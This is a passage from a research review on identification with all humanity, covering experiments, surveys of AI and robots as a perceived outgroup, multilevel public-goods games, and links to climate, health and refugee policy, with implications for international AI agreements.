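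Most of the evidence on the origins of identification with humanity depends on adults' memories. The Polish participants were 47 on average, so many were describing friendships from more than thirty years earlier. A woman who values diversity now may remember the one foreign child in her class, while a less interested classmate has forgotten him. Even accurate memories wouldn't show that these friendships shaped later attitudes, because open-minded parents may choose mixed neighborhoods and also influence their children in other ways, including through their genes. *The temporal stability of in-group favoritism is mostly attributable to genetic factors* (Lewis and Bates, 2017) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of adult twins. Favoring one's own group isn't simply the opposite of identifying with humanity, but the result is a reason to be careful about crediting childhood experiences.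 Researchers could get better evidence by following children into adulthood.

Experiments don't rely on people's memories. Hamer and McFarland describe one in which Germans who imagined chatting with a Paraguayan scored higher on the IWAH afterward than a control group. This suggests contact can have some effect, though imagining a chat is very different from having a childhood friend.

### Experiments that try to raise it

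Researchers have found it hard to raise identification with humanity on purpose. *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?* (Sparkman, Kleive and Ngu, 2022) cites eleven earlier experiments that tried to strengthen identification as global citizens through educational activities, persuasion, subliminal cues and other methods, with little success. The paper on those experiments appeared in a journal for null results. Other failed attempts probably went unpublished, so the published successes may make identification with humanity look easier to raise than it is.

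Sparkman and colleagues ran two experiments, telling participants that the experiments tested memory and language. In the first, 297 students in Wisconsin each looked at a photograph of the Earth from space, a cartoon of a globe surrounded by hands, or a house made of geometric shapes. Those who saw the Earth or the globe then wrote for three minutes about what it means to be human and what they have in common with people all over the world. The others wrote about triangles and rectangles. The second experiment, with 378 US adults, used the Earth photograph and the shapes.

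The exercise slightly strengthened people's sense of belonging to humanity. In the second experiment, scores on the belonging items were 0.24 standard deviations higher after the Earth photograph than after the shapes. The first experiment gave a similar estimate, 0.27, but it had fewer people, so the result could have been due to chance. Concern for humanity did not rise in either experiment.

Behavior did not change either. The students who had written about being human were no more willing to wear masks, clean surfaces or keep their distance, and the adults were no more willing to wear masks, keep their distance or get a booster vaccine. Sparkman and colleagues also offered everyone a tedious task, searching a long list for strings of digits, that earned a small donation for each correct answer. In the second experiment, the money paid for rides to vaccination sites. People who had thought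 about humanity raised about $1.00 each, compared with $0.88 for the others, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

Identification with humanity may still affect behavior despite these results. In the second experiment, people's belonging scores correlated at only .17 with their overall health intentions. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, raising belonging by 0.24 standard deviations should raise intentions by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The experiment would have needed more than 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a small effect, and it had about 190. The experiments do show that a few minutes of reflection on being human makes little practical difference.

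Sparkman and colleagues suspect that they strengthened people's sense of belonging to humanity, when concern for humanity should matter more in decisions to help. They point to an earlier experiment by Reese and colleagues, one of the few in which behavior changed too. Pictures of the globe raised concern by 0.41 standard deviations and donations to a local charity by 0.43. But Sparkman and colleagues used the same cartoon globe with their students and found no effect on concern (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations), so the earlier result may not be reliable.

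A more substantial message may work better. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how humanity could unite to address global challenges* (2024) describes two studies by Lukas Reinhardt and Harvey Whitehouse with more than a thousand Americans. In one, participants watched a talk by the journalist A. J. Jacobs about humanity's common ancestry. Afterwards, they reported stronger bonds with humanity than a control group who answered the questions before watching. They also felt closer to supporters of the opposing political party. This second result is more impressive because a talk about ancestry doesn't obviously refer to political opponents.

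In the other study, mothers felt closer to women elsewhere in the world if they had experiences of motherhood in common. This shows that a bond can cross borders, but the bond is with other mothers rather than humanity as a whole, and mothers might feel no closer to people who aren't mothers.

In both studies, people who felt closer to a worldwide group also favored it more when deciding how to split hypothetical money. The University of Oxford says such choices predict real ones very accurately. That may be true in general, but participants who have just watched a talk about the human family may also want to look consistent. The studies could have settled this by using real money.

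A 2025 preprint, *Uncovering and targeting individual differences predicting identification with all humanity*, tested tasks based on three other ideas: that people everywhere share similar morals, that humans resemble animals, and that there is hope for society. The hope task raised identification with humanity, but also with people's community and country. The tasks on morals and animals raised identification with the community and had smaller effects on identification with humanity. The tasks may have made people feel warmer toward groups in general, in which case adjusted scores might show no change. All the reported effects are on questionnaire answers.

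Little is known about how long these effects last. Sparkman and colleagues measured everything within minutes of the writing task. The longest intervention that Hamer and McFarland describe is a nine-week compassion course, after which adults scored higher on the IWAH. Such a course could plausibly change a person's outlook for longer than seeing a photograph would, but it would be very hard to give to a whole electorate.

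### Could AI be the outgroup that humanity lacks?

Humanity has no human outgroup, but intelligent machines might serve as one. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) point out in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that Christians and Muslims hold different beliefs but are both made of flesh and blood. The differences between people may look small compared with the differences between people and robots.

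Only some nonhuman things can play this role. According to Wang and Peng, people compare their group with another only if the two are similar and close. Berkeley's football team, for example, compares itself with Stanford's football team but not with Stanford's baseball team. AI would therefore need to seem humanlike and close to humans in ability, which a virus never does. If AI does have this effect, that difference might help explain why the pandemic did not.

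There is also a good argument for the opposite prediction. If robots take jobs, people will compete harder for those that remain, and may become more hostile to immigrants and minorities.

Jackson and colleagues tested these predictions in six studies with US participants. (They give a total of 3,312 people, although the samples they describe add up to slightly over 3,000.)

**Anxiety about robots.** In the first study, 181 people rated how anxious robots and various human groups made them. People more anxious about robots tended to be less prejudiced, with correlations between −.16 and −.25. For part of the analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their answers. This corrects for some people rating everything high, but it also pushes the correlation downward, because someone who rates robots above her average must rate other things below it.

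In the second study, people read a newspaper article claiming either that robots were taking more and more human jobs or that automation was largely a myth. The analysis included the 323 people who passed attention checks. Those who had read about the rise of robots were about 0.2 standard deviations less prejudiced than the others, but two of the three results were only just statistically significant and the third was not. There was also no neutral article, so the reassuring one may have made people more prejudiced.

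In the third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about having an immigrant or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation in roles such as their child's spouse or their doctor. Half also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and this half rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the others did. But the comparison with a robot may have changed how participants used the scale without changing how they felt about those groups.

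In the fourth study, 729 people imagined being treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses. When everyone in the community was human, Black workers received $4.67 less than White workers on average. When robots were members too, the gap was $1.29. The gap for Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could have been due to chance. Of the six studies, this one comes closest to measuring behavior, although it involved no real money.

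The fifth study measured common identity directly. In it, 583 people wrote about the growing robot workforce, an anxious moment or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve groups, such as Muslims and Hispanics, into a box that included themselves or a box that did not. Writing about robots led people to put about one more group in the box with themselves. Prejudice did not differ between those who wrote about robots and those who didn't.

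Jackson and colleagues nevertheless report that robots reduced prejudice indirectly, since the essay led people to include more groups in their own box, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. I would put little weight on this result, because someone who puts Muslims in her own box will naturally report less anxiety about them, whatever she has just written about.

**Imagining more robots.** The sixth study gives the clearest result on identification with humanity. Some of its 607 participants read that robots might soon marry people, take their jobs and run for office. When asked to show their closeness to humanity by choosing a pair of overlapping circles, they reported feeling about 0.45 standard deviations closer than a control group did. They also rated outgroups about 5 points higher out of 100. The effects were similar for White, Black and Hispanic Americans. However,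 the text also told participants to "consider how you might feel about other humans" as robots spread, which comes close to telling them what the researchers hoped to find.

These studies make it fairly likely that thinking about humanlike robots can make people feel closer to humanity for a few minutes. They are weaker evidence about international cooperation, because the outgroups were mostly minorities and immigrants at home, not people in other countries. But Jackson and colleagues also found that, among 37 countries, prejudice had risen more in those that automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen too.

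### Does using AI have the same effect?

Wang and Peng asked whether people who know AI better identify more with humanity. They distinguished exposure, meaning how often someone uses simple AI products, from experience, which requires some understanding of how AI works. Among 806 Chinese adults in June 2020, the correlation between experience and identification with humanity was .30, while exposure had no clear relationship to identification. In a later survey of 981 people, experience still predicted identification after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education and time abroad, but people with more exposure identified slightly less with humanity.

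Wang and Peng's explanation is that people with more experience see AI as more humanlike and closer to human ability, and so as an outgroup. The evidence for this is inconsistent. These perceptions accounted for only about a tenth of the link between experience and identification in the 2020 sample, but for most of it in a new sample of 886 people half a year later.

The first two surveys measured identification with humanity as each person's score for humanity minus their score for Chinese people, so AI specialists who felt less attached to China would appear to identify more with humanity. A final survey of 90 Chinese and 87 Americans used the raw humanity score and found correlations of .36 for the Chinese and .71 for the Americans. The raw score avoids the problem with national attachment, but it is again affected by some people's habit of choosing high numbers for everything, which may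 be why the American figure is so high. The relationship appears with both kinds of score, so neither problem is likely to explain all of it. However, the relationship may exist because curious, outward-looking people are drawn to both new technology and humanity.

These surveys also predate ChatGPT. Chatbots seem far more humanlike than most of the products people used in 2020, which should strengthen the effect if Wang and Peng are right. But people can use a chatbot every day without understanding how it works, and that kind of use is closer to exposure.

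### When robots make people less helpful

Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion from the eight studies in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*. Two of the studies used large European surveys. Among 26,751 people in 2012, those who felt more threatened by robots were less supportive of humanitarian aid. Among 27,901 people in 2017, those who felt more threatened tended to live in countries that scored lower on an index of giving. Because the index is measured by country and correlates at .81 with national income, this result shows little about whether threatened individuals give less than other people in their country.

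The experiments are more informative. Videos and writing tasks that made robots seem threatening lowered people's willingness to help, apparently by raising collective anxiety (roughly, worry on behalf of a group). In a final experiment with 161 people, those who had written about the threat also did less when asked to write letters of encouragement to people in need. This was real behavior, unlike the bonuses in Jackson and colleagues' imaginary community.

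Some of the disagreement between the studies disappears when one looks at what each of them measured.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, sixth study | Reading about a future with many robots | Closeness to humanity | Higher |
| Wang and Peng, survey of 981 people | Believing that AI will replace almost all jobs | Identification with humanity | Higher |
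| Jackson and colleagues, second study | Article on the rise of robots | Prejudice toward outgroups | Slightly lower |
| Xu and colleagues, fifth study | News pages about robots, more or less threatening | Willingness to help | Lower toward the outgroup, unchanged toward the ingroup |
| Xu and colleagues, seventh study | Writing about the threat from robots | Letters to people in need | Less help |

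The results on identification and helping are compatible, because a person can feel closer to humanity and still be less willing to help anyone, especially if she is worried about her own future. The experiments and the 37-country data are also compatible, since reading an article for five minutes is very different from living through decades of job losses.

The conflict over outgroups is harder to resolve. For their fifth, 400-person study, Xu and colleagues adapted the news pages from Jackson and colleagues. If robots make outsiders feel like part of "us", people should stay at least as willing to help outsiders as to help their own group. Instead, only help for outsiders fell. Perhaps people express tolerance more readily when it requires no sacrifice, or perhaps one study's pages were more frightening than the other's. Jackson and colleagues suggested that robots unite people when seen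 as a rival group and divide them when seen as an economic force. An experiment that varied which way robots were presented, and measured both prejudice and real help for people abroad, could show which explanation is right.

Also, the threat in most of these studies was job loss, which people can try to avoid at one another's expense. An AI disaster that endangered everyone would give them less reason to compete, so warnings about it might bring people together more than warnings about unemployment, though none of these experiments tested that.

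## Do people who identify with humanity give more when money is at stake?

In experiments, people who feel more attached to the world give slightly more of their own money to it. The best-known evidence comes from a real-money experiment that Nancy Buchan, Gianluca Grimalda, Marilynn Brewer and colleagues ran in six countries. It measured belonging without asking about concern, so it avoids the overlap between the IWAH's concern items and helping.

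### How the multilevel public-goods game works

In an ordinary public-goods game, people divide money between themselves and one shared pot. A multilevel game has a small pot and a larger one, so people also choose how widely to share. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, describe the version used in the six countries. Each participant received ten tokens, worth about 50 US cents each in local purchasing power, and could put them in three places:

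- A private account paid the participant one token for every token put in.
- A local pot belonged to the participant and three others from the same area. The researchers doubled its contents and split them equally.
- A world pot belonged to those four people and two groups of four from other countries. The researchers tripled its contents and split them equally among all twelve.

The table shows what happens to a single token.

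| Where the token goes | Giver gets | Three local people get, in total | Eight foreigners get, in total | Everyone gets, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private account | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local pot | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| World pot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |

A selfish participant should keep all her tokens, because she loses half of each token she gives to her local pot and three quarters of each token she gives to the world pot. If all twelve people keep everything, each ends up with 10 tokens. If all give everything to their local pots, each gets 20, and if all give everything to the world pot, each gets 30. But someone who keeps her tokens while the other eleven give everything to the world pot gets 37.5.

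The first section's weights suggest how each choice might reflect a person's concern for others. If she cares equally about all eleven others, the world pot is her best choice when she gives each of them a weight above about 0.27 (0.75 divided by 2.75). The local pot can be best only for someone who cares more about local people than about foreigners. For example, someone who values local people as much as herself should choose the world pot only if she gives each foreigner a weight above one half.

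Participants also played two other rounds. One had only a private account and a local pot, and the other replaced the world pot with a national pot but kept the same multipliers. Participants stayed anonymous and learned nothing about the results between rounds. The researchers did not name the other countries, to keep stereotypes about nationalities from affecting the choices.

The team recruited about 200 adults in each of the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran, balancing age, gender and social class. In most countries they recruited in one large city, such as Milan or Buenos Aires, and in smaller places within about 100 miles of it. The samples are more varied than the usual student samples, but they don't represent whole countries.

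### How much more do people give?

Participants rated how attached they felt to "the world as a whole", how strongly they defined themselves as members of it, and how close they felt to its other members. They answered the same questions about their local community and country. These questions resemble the belonging items of the IWAH, although "the world as a whole" could also make people think of animals or the planet.

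In *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, Buchan, Brewer and colleagues (2011) found that people who identified more with the world gave more to the world pot. Grimalda and colleagues (2023) estimated that people with the highest possible score for identification with the world gave 1.77 more tokens out of ten than people with the lowest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.55. This estimate accounts for local and national identification, country, several demographic factors and how much each person gave in the local-only round. Neither local nor national identification clearly predicted giving to the world pot.

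The 1.77 tokens are worth about 89 cents. If they would otherwise have gone to the private account, the giver loses about 66 cents and the other eleven people gain about $2.43 in total. But few people are at the extremes, and a person who answers one step higher on all three four-point questions gives only about 30 cents more.

One weakness is that participants answered the questions after the game, so someone who had just given six tokens to the world pot may have said she felt attached to the world partly to be consistent. But participants had not yet seen their earnings, so a good result could not have made them feel warmer toward foreigners.

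The link was statistically clear in five of the six countries, including the United States, but not in Russia. It was significantly stronger in Iran than in any other country. These differences are uncertain because each country's analysis included roughly 120 to 200 people. The study did not include China.

Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues analyzed this experiment in papers from 2009, 2011, 2018 and 2023. The later papers use data from the same participants to address new questions, so their agreement with the earlier ones doesn't count as replication.

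### Do they care more, or only expect more from others?

People who identify with the world might give more simply because they expect others to give. Brewer points out in *Social Identity, Depersonalized Trust, and Social Cohesion* that people who contribute to a shared effort risk being exploited unless they can count on the others. In this game, giving a token to the world pot costs the giver three quarters of a token whatever others do, but many people are willing to do their share only if they think others will do theirs.

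The researchers therefore asked participants to guess how much the others had given. The 2011 paper reports that identification with the world predicted giving to the world pot even after accounting for these expectations. In a mediation analysis by Grimalda and colleagues (2023), people with the highest identification gave 1.57 tokens more to the world pot than people with the lowest. This analysis uses a slightly different method from the one behind the 1.77 figure. Higher expectations accounted for 0.63 of the 1.57 tokens, or 40%, and did not explain the other 0.94.

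I would not take the 40% too literally. Guesses are a rough measure of what people expect, so expectations may also explain some of the remaining 0.94 tokens. But the analysis could also attribute too much to expectations, because generous people may assume that others are like them, and their guesses would then partly reflect their own giving. A trait such as general trust could also raise identification, expectations and giving together. Still, the result makes it less likely that people who identify with the world give more only because they are optimistic about others.

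People who identified more strongly with humanity expected others to give more in all three rounds. Their guesses about the local and national pots were no less accurate than other people's, because pessimists made errors too. For the world pot, the guesses of people with the highest identification were further off by 0.80 tokens out of ten.

Caring and optimism both make a country more willing to sign a treaty. As in the first section's example, caring makes it accept a higher risk that others will cheat, while optimism makes it think cheating is less likely. The difference matters because support that rests on optimism could collapse at the first report of cheating, and optimists may also see too little need for inspections.

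### Giving to neighbors and compatriots

Grimalda and colleagues (2023) found that people who identify with the world gave more to those close to home. The table shows how many more tokens people with the highest score on each kind of identification gave than people with the lowest score.

| Pot | Identification with the world | Identification with the country | Identification with the local community |
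|---|---|---|---|
| Local pot, when it was the only one | +1.34 | −1.34 | +0.34 (not significant) |
| National pot | +1.28 | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |
| World pot | +1.77 | −0.36 (not significant) | −0.48 (not significant) |

This suggests that global loyalty does not replace other loyalties, but it also makes the result for the world pot harder to interpret. If people who say they feel attached to the world give more to everyone, the questions about attachment may partly measure a general willingness to cooperate.

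Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The world-pot figure already adjusts for what each person gave in the local-only round, so it reflects giving beyond ordinary local generosity. When the researchers analyzed all three rounds together, the link was about equally strong for the national and world pots, but about one token weaker for the local pot than for the world pot. Identification with the world therefore seems to predict cooperation with large groups of strangers in general, and perhaps not with foreigners in particular.

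The −1.34 for national identification means that people who identified more with their country gave less than others who identified just as strongly with the world and with their local community. The adjusted IWAH score compared Ana with Ben in much the same way. But people who identified more with their country usually identified more with the world too, and identifying with the world went with giving more, so the −1.34 does not mean that loving one's country makes people less generous.

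### Does globalization help?

*Globalization, Social Identity, and Cooperation* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2015) sets out two opposite predictions about globalization. Contact with the wider world might lead people to see foreigners as part of "us", or it might make them cling more tightly to their nation and traditions. The 2009 paper tested these predictions with the six-country data and found that people with more global connections, and people in more globalized countries, gave more to the world pot.

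Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018), in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, asked whether identification with the world explains why people with more global connections give more. They measured each person's connections with 30 questions about how often and over what distances people used things such as email. In every country, people identified less with the world than with their nation on average, though the gap was fairly small in the United States. Better-connected people identified more with the world, and this accounted for about 32% of the link between their connections and their giving.

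The researchers recognized that people partly choose their connections. Someone who already cares about foreigners may seek out foreign friends and news, so her connections may result from her outlook. To examine this, they replaced global connections with membership of voluntary associations or past donations to disaster and poverty relief, but neither predicted giving to the world pot as well as global connections did.

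The result for donations is awkward, however. If people who report helping with disasters and poverty abroad don't clearly give more to the world pot, the game may be a poor guide to generosity outside the laboratory. (Self-reported donations are a poor guide too.)

In the 45-country study by Hamer and colleagues, students in more globalized countries identified somewhat less with humanity. This conflicts with the claim about countries but not with the claim about individuals, because a pattern among people within each country can run in the opposite direction from a pattern among countries, as these invented scores on a five-point scale show.

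| | Share of people with many foreign contacts | Average score, few contacts | Average score, many contacts | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More globalized country | 80% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Less globalized country | 20% | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

In both countries, people with many foreign contacts score half a point higher than people with few. Yet the country where fewer people have many foreign contacts has the higher average, because something else, such as shared hardship or a tradition like Ubuntu, raises everyone's score there.

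The individual pattern held when Grimalda and colleagues (2018) compared people only with others in the same country. Their country pattern is much weaker evidence because the analysis included almost 1,000 people but only six countries, and everyone in a country has the same score for its level of globalization. Among otherwise similar people, Iranians and Argentines identified least with the world, and a different choice of countries could easily have reversed the country pattern.

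Hamer and colleagues studied many more countries and checked that their questions worked the same way in each. Grimalda and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that they did not check this. The comparison is imperfect because Hamer and colleagues' participants were students and the two studies asked different questions in different years, but I would trust the larger study on differences between countries. The 2009 result on giving could still be right, since Hamer and colleagues did not measure giving, but it also rests on only six countries.

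### Later experiments

*Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers ran a similar game online with people from the United States, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. They sorted participants into low, medium and high "global consciousness" by combining the IWAH with two other questionnaires, on cosmopolitan attitudes and on openness to other cultures. Participants first answered these between March and May 2021 and played the game in July or August. This avoids the timing problem in the six-country experiment, since nobody could adjust those answers to match what they gave in the game.

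The 1,459 people who took part in both rounds behaved roughly as expected.

| Global consciousness | Kept | Gave to the world pot |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.6% | 30.2% |
| Medium | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| High | 34.1% | 36.8% |

The gap of 6.6 percentage points between the high and low groups equals about two thirds of a token out of ten. Global consciousness accounted for less than 1% of the variation in giving to the world pot, so it does little to predict what any particular person will do. About 70% of the original participants dropped out before the game, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

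The IWAH also predicted choices in this game on its own, though the version used included items about concern. Liu and colleagues also had people play a two-person game with a partner from another society. People high in global consciousness gave their partner 56% of the money, while those low in it gave 45%. There was no such difference in an earlier round of the same game with fewer people.

For AI, the most interesting comparison is between the United States and China. Americans low in global consciousness gave less to the world pot than other Americans, while in China the three groups did not clearly differ. This could mean that identification with humanity does less to promote global cooperation in China. But the study had only about 430 participants across the two countries at that stage, so it could easily have missed a modest link in China.

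In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025) studied repeated play in 171 groups of six, each with a made-up name and split into two local groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, a player could keep a coin or invest it, and all six players earned a bonus if at least four invested in the six-person group's pot.

Before playing, participants dragged a circle labeled "Me" toward each group to show how close they felt to it. Those who felt closer to the group of six than to their local group were more likely to invest in the group of six in the first round. Later, people's identification with the group of six tended to rise when it reached its target, so cooperation may strengthen identification as well as result from it. If the same happens between countries, a modest agreement that works, such as an incident channel, might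 help build support for a more demanding one. However, this is a large extrapolation from a game in which six strangers played for coins worth five pence each.

In the same experiment, a local alternative drew cooperation away from the larger group. Players invested in the group of six 68% of the time when it was the only group available, but 45% of the time when they could also invest in a local group for an equal bonus. Increasing the larger group's bonus by a quarter raised this to 61%. Most of the lost investment had gone to the local groups, and players kept their coins about as often in all three versions.

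### What carries over to AI agreements?

A blog post about the 2009 paper, *The future of human cooperation*, called its results "only minuscule evidence" on whether globalization makes people more cooperative. The game provides no stronger evidence on whether people would support an AI treaty.

Each round of the six-country game involved $5 per person, while an AI agreement could affect jobs, economic growth and national security. Helpful behavior in experiments also predicts helpful behavior in real life only weakly. Grimalda and colleagues (2023) cite a review that found an average correlation of 0.14 between the two.

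The game also had no rival power. Participants had little reason to try to stay ahead of unnamed foreigners, and on average they gave about as much to the world pot as to the national one. A named competitor could change that, especially since *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that people cooperate more with their compatriots. A participant who wanted to stay ahead of foreigners would keep all her tokens, because a token in the world pot pays each foreigner as much as it pays her.

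No one assigned participants to identify with the world, so the results help predict who will cooperate but don't show that a campaign to strengthen identification would increase cooperation. Grimalda and colleagues mention their own earlier experiment, in which simple prompts about the global side of COVID-19 did not increase donations. That fits Sparkman and colleagues' finding that brief exercises hardly change behavior.

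The biggest difference between the game and an AI treaty may be that participants gave privately and could not make others give too. Suppose the twelve people could instead vote on a rule forcing everyone to put all ten tokens in the world pot. A completely selfish person should vote yes, because she would get 30 tokens instead of the 10 she would have if everyone kept theirs. If people trust inspectors to enforce an AI treaty, those who care little about foreigners may therefore support it too. Identification with humanity would then predict support less well than it predicts giving in the game.

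But unlike the twelve players, countries developing AI do not have equal endowments and returns. A country that expects to win the race might do better without a treaty, even if every country would obey it. Its citizens would then have a selfish reason to vote no, so concern for people abroad could again affect how they vote.

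## Do they support more international action on climate, disease and refugees?

People who identify more with humanity are usually more concerned about climate change and more willing to follow health advice in a pandemic and to accept refugees. But someone can worry about a global problem without wanting her country to pay for a solution or give up any power. Studies of support for treaties, international bodies with authority and taxes spent abroad are therefore better guides to support for AI cooperation. There are fewer of these studies, and the best of them did not use the IWAH.

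### Climate change

Pong and Tam (2023), in *Relationship between global identity and pro-environmental behavior and environmental concern*, reviewed 35 studies published by April 2022. Thirty of them reported a simple correlation between identification with humanity (under various names) and an environmental attitude or behavior, and 29 of those found a significant link.

That is good evidence that a link exists, but little evidence of how large it is, because the review counts significant results and does not average the effects. One analysis used World Values Survey answers from 40,330 people, and in a sample that large even a correlation of .01 would be statistically significant. The review also covers only journal articles in English, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

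The broadest evidence is about how concerned people are. In two analyses of the World Values Survey, covering 43 and 56 countries, people who saw themselves as world citizens worried more about global warming or felt more responsible for the environment. There are exceptions. In a sample of 1,249 Americans, for example, world citizens did not rate climate change as clearly more severe than other people did.

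Research on private behavior relies mostly on what people say they do or intend to do. Only five of the 35 studies that Pong and Tam summarize measured support for policies. Four were about climate policy in Germany and the UK, and one was about food waste in the US, with between 258 and 508 people in each study. All five found more support among people who identified more with humanity, but Pong and Tam's summary doesn't mention any question about a treaty or an international body.

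In one of the five, a study of 317 people in Germany, those who identified more with humanity felt more ashamed of flying and were more supportive of policies for low-carbon transport, but they were not clearly more likely to avoid flying. People with high scores on the concern part of the IWAH did cause fewer emissions by flying, while the belonging part made no clear difference. As in the imagined vote on the public-goods game, supporting a rule for everyone may be easier than giving up one's own flights while others keep theirs. A weak link between identification and private behavior therefore doesn't necessarily mean a weak link with support for an AI agreement.

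The link between identifying with humanity and behavior often weakens when researchers account for other attitudes. Two studies asked the same questions about saving resources and recycling in six samples, two from the US and one each from mainland China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Brazil. In all six, people who felt they belonged to humanity reported more sustainable behavior. After the researchers adjusted for five other factors, including national belonging, views on globalization and personal environmental risk, the link remained significant only in Taiwan, the Netherlands and one of the US samples.

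These results don't show much about differences between countries, since the Dutch sample had only 45 people and the Brazilian one 116. Adjusting for the five attitudes may also have removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure, because one of them, "world-mindedness", is very close to identification with humanity.

### Disease

Barragan, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding*, collected 2,566 responses from 87 countries and territories between April and June 2020, and analyzed 2,537 of them. Participants said how likely they were to follow four World Health Organization recommendations, such as washing their hands and keeping their distance. They also faced four imaginary choices:

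- how many of their family's ten face masks to give to a local hospital
- whether to help a person with COVID-19 symptoms on a lonely road
- whether to go shopping for a family that needed food
- whether to call an ambulance for a stranger, and wait for it, when other people were nearby

Of the ten predictors tested, only identification with humanity predicted all five outcomes. The other nine included age, gender, education, local restrictions, and identification with one's community and nation.

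The effects were modest. According to the published coefficients, someone one standard deviation above average in identification with humanity would give about 12% more masks, or a little over half a mask more, than an otherwise similar person with average identification. Their chance of helping the person on the road would be about 79% instead of 73%, and their chance of calling the ambulance about 93% instead of 91%. Barragan and colleagues emphasize that identification's average effect was more than twice that of any other predictor. But that effect was about 0.12 on their own measure, and researchers usually consider even 0.2 small.

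The link in this study is probably also stronger because all four IWAH items it used came from the concern part, which overlaps with helping. In Sparkman and colleagues' study of US adults, which avoids some of this overlap, belonging correlated at only .17 with health intentions.

None of the five outcomes involves another country or a government policy. The shopping question involved going out despite strong advice to stay at home, so participants who identified more with humanity were more likely to follow some official advice and more likely to disregard other advice to help someone.

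### Refugees and civilian casualties

Questions about refugees are closer to questions about AI cooperation because they concern what a government should do for foreigners. *Identification With All Humanity, Support for Refugees and for Extreme Counter-Terrorism Measures* (Bassett and Cleveland, 2019) surveyed 202 people online in late 2015, most of them from South Carolina. Participants said whether the US should give money and humanitarian aid to refugees from countries such as Syria, and whether it should accept more of them. They also rated statements supporting extreme measures against terrorism, such as killing terrorist leaders even if thousands of civilians were hurt.

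Identification with humanity correlated at .39 with support for refugees and at −.21 with support for extreme measures. The correlations were stronger, at .51 and −.39, among people who were equally attached to their community and to America. As with Ana and Ben, this comparison separates people who feel especially close to humanity from those who feel warmly about every group.

Left-wing politics or some other trait might explain both identification with humanity and the policy views. Researchers check for this by measuring how much better they can predict an outcome when they add identification with humanity to a model that already contains other explanations (incremental prediction). Bassett and Cleveland built their model in three steps, and the table shows how much of the variation in people's answers it explained at each step.

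| Predictors in the model | Support for refugees | Support for extreme measures |
|---|---|---|
| Age, religiosity, conservatism, authoritarianism and support for group hierarchy | 33.8% | 39.3% |
| The same, plus identification with community and America | 34.0% | 43.0% |
| The same, plus identification with humanity | 42.0% | 45.5% |

Identification with humanity therefore adds 8 percentage points for refugees and 2.5 for extreme measures. Eight points is a lot to add to a model that already includes political views and two of the best-known predictors of prejudice.

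But the sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own Facebook pages. Participants also answered the refugee questions before the IWAH, which raises the same worry about consistency as in the six-country game.

A second study, of 126 students, again found more support for refugees among those who identified more with humanity, but it found no link with extreme measures. This is weak evidence against a link, because a study of that size would fail to detect a correlation of −.21 about a third of the time.

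### Costly global policies

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) examines a proposal that resembles a demanding AI agreement in some ways. Under the "Global Climate Scheme", the world would cap its carbon emissions, companies would buy permits to emit, and the revenue would fund an equal basic income for every adult on Earth. The average person in a rich country would lose money, and the survey stated how much. In 2023, 54% of 5,000 Americans supported the scheme, as did 76% of 3,000 people in France, Germany, Spain and the UK.

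People might say they support a costly policy to sound generous, so Fabre and colleagues checked the answers with a list experiment. Some people saw a list of policies that included the scheme, others saw the same list without it, and each person reported only how many of the policies they supported. Nobody had to reveal their view of the scheme, but the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share supported it. By this method, support was 52% in the US and 72% in Europe, close to the direct answers.

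Most of the support also remained when the researchers asked people whether they would sign a petition and told them the result would be sent to their country's leader. Among Europeans, 69% were willing to sign. Arguments made more difference, with support among Americans 11 percentage points lower after they read six points against the scheme and three in favor. A real campaign by the scheme's opponents would last much longer than a survey.

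Fabre and colleagues also asked people which group they defend when they vote. Twenty-two percent chose humans, 20% chose all sentient beings, including animals, 33% chose their fellow citizens (or Europeans), and 15% chose themselves and their families. So 42% put humanity or a wider group first, but more than 60% of the combined sample supported the climate scheme. Even if all of the 42% supported it, about a third of its supporters must have put a narrower group first.

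Other answers suggest why. Only 11% wanted their country's diplomats to defend its interests in climate negotiations even against global justice, while the largest group, 38%, wanted them to defend those interests as far as global justice allows. When people described the scheme in their own words, they mentioned the environment, which affects them too, much more often than poverty. Supporters of an AI agreement could likewise be thinking mainly of their own families' safety.

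A person's answer to the voting question still helps predict their views. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) surveyed 12,001 people in eleven countries, including the US, Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. This time, 45% chose humans or sentient beings as the group they defend. The table shows how much of the variation in support two models explained. The first used vote, country, age, gender, education, income and a few other characteristics, and the second added the group that each person defends.

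| What people were asked to support | Without the group they defend | With the group they defend |
|---|---|---|
| The Global Climate Scheme | 10% | 14% |
| Ten policies under international discussion, such as more foreign aid and a levy on shipping emissions | 15% | 20% |

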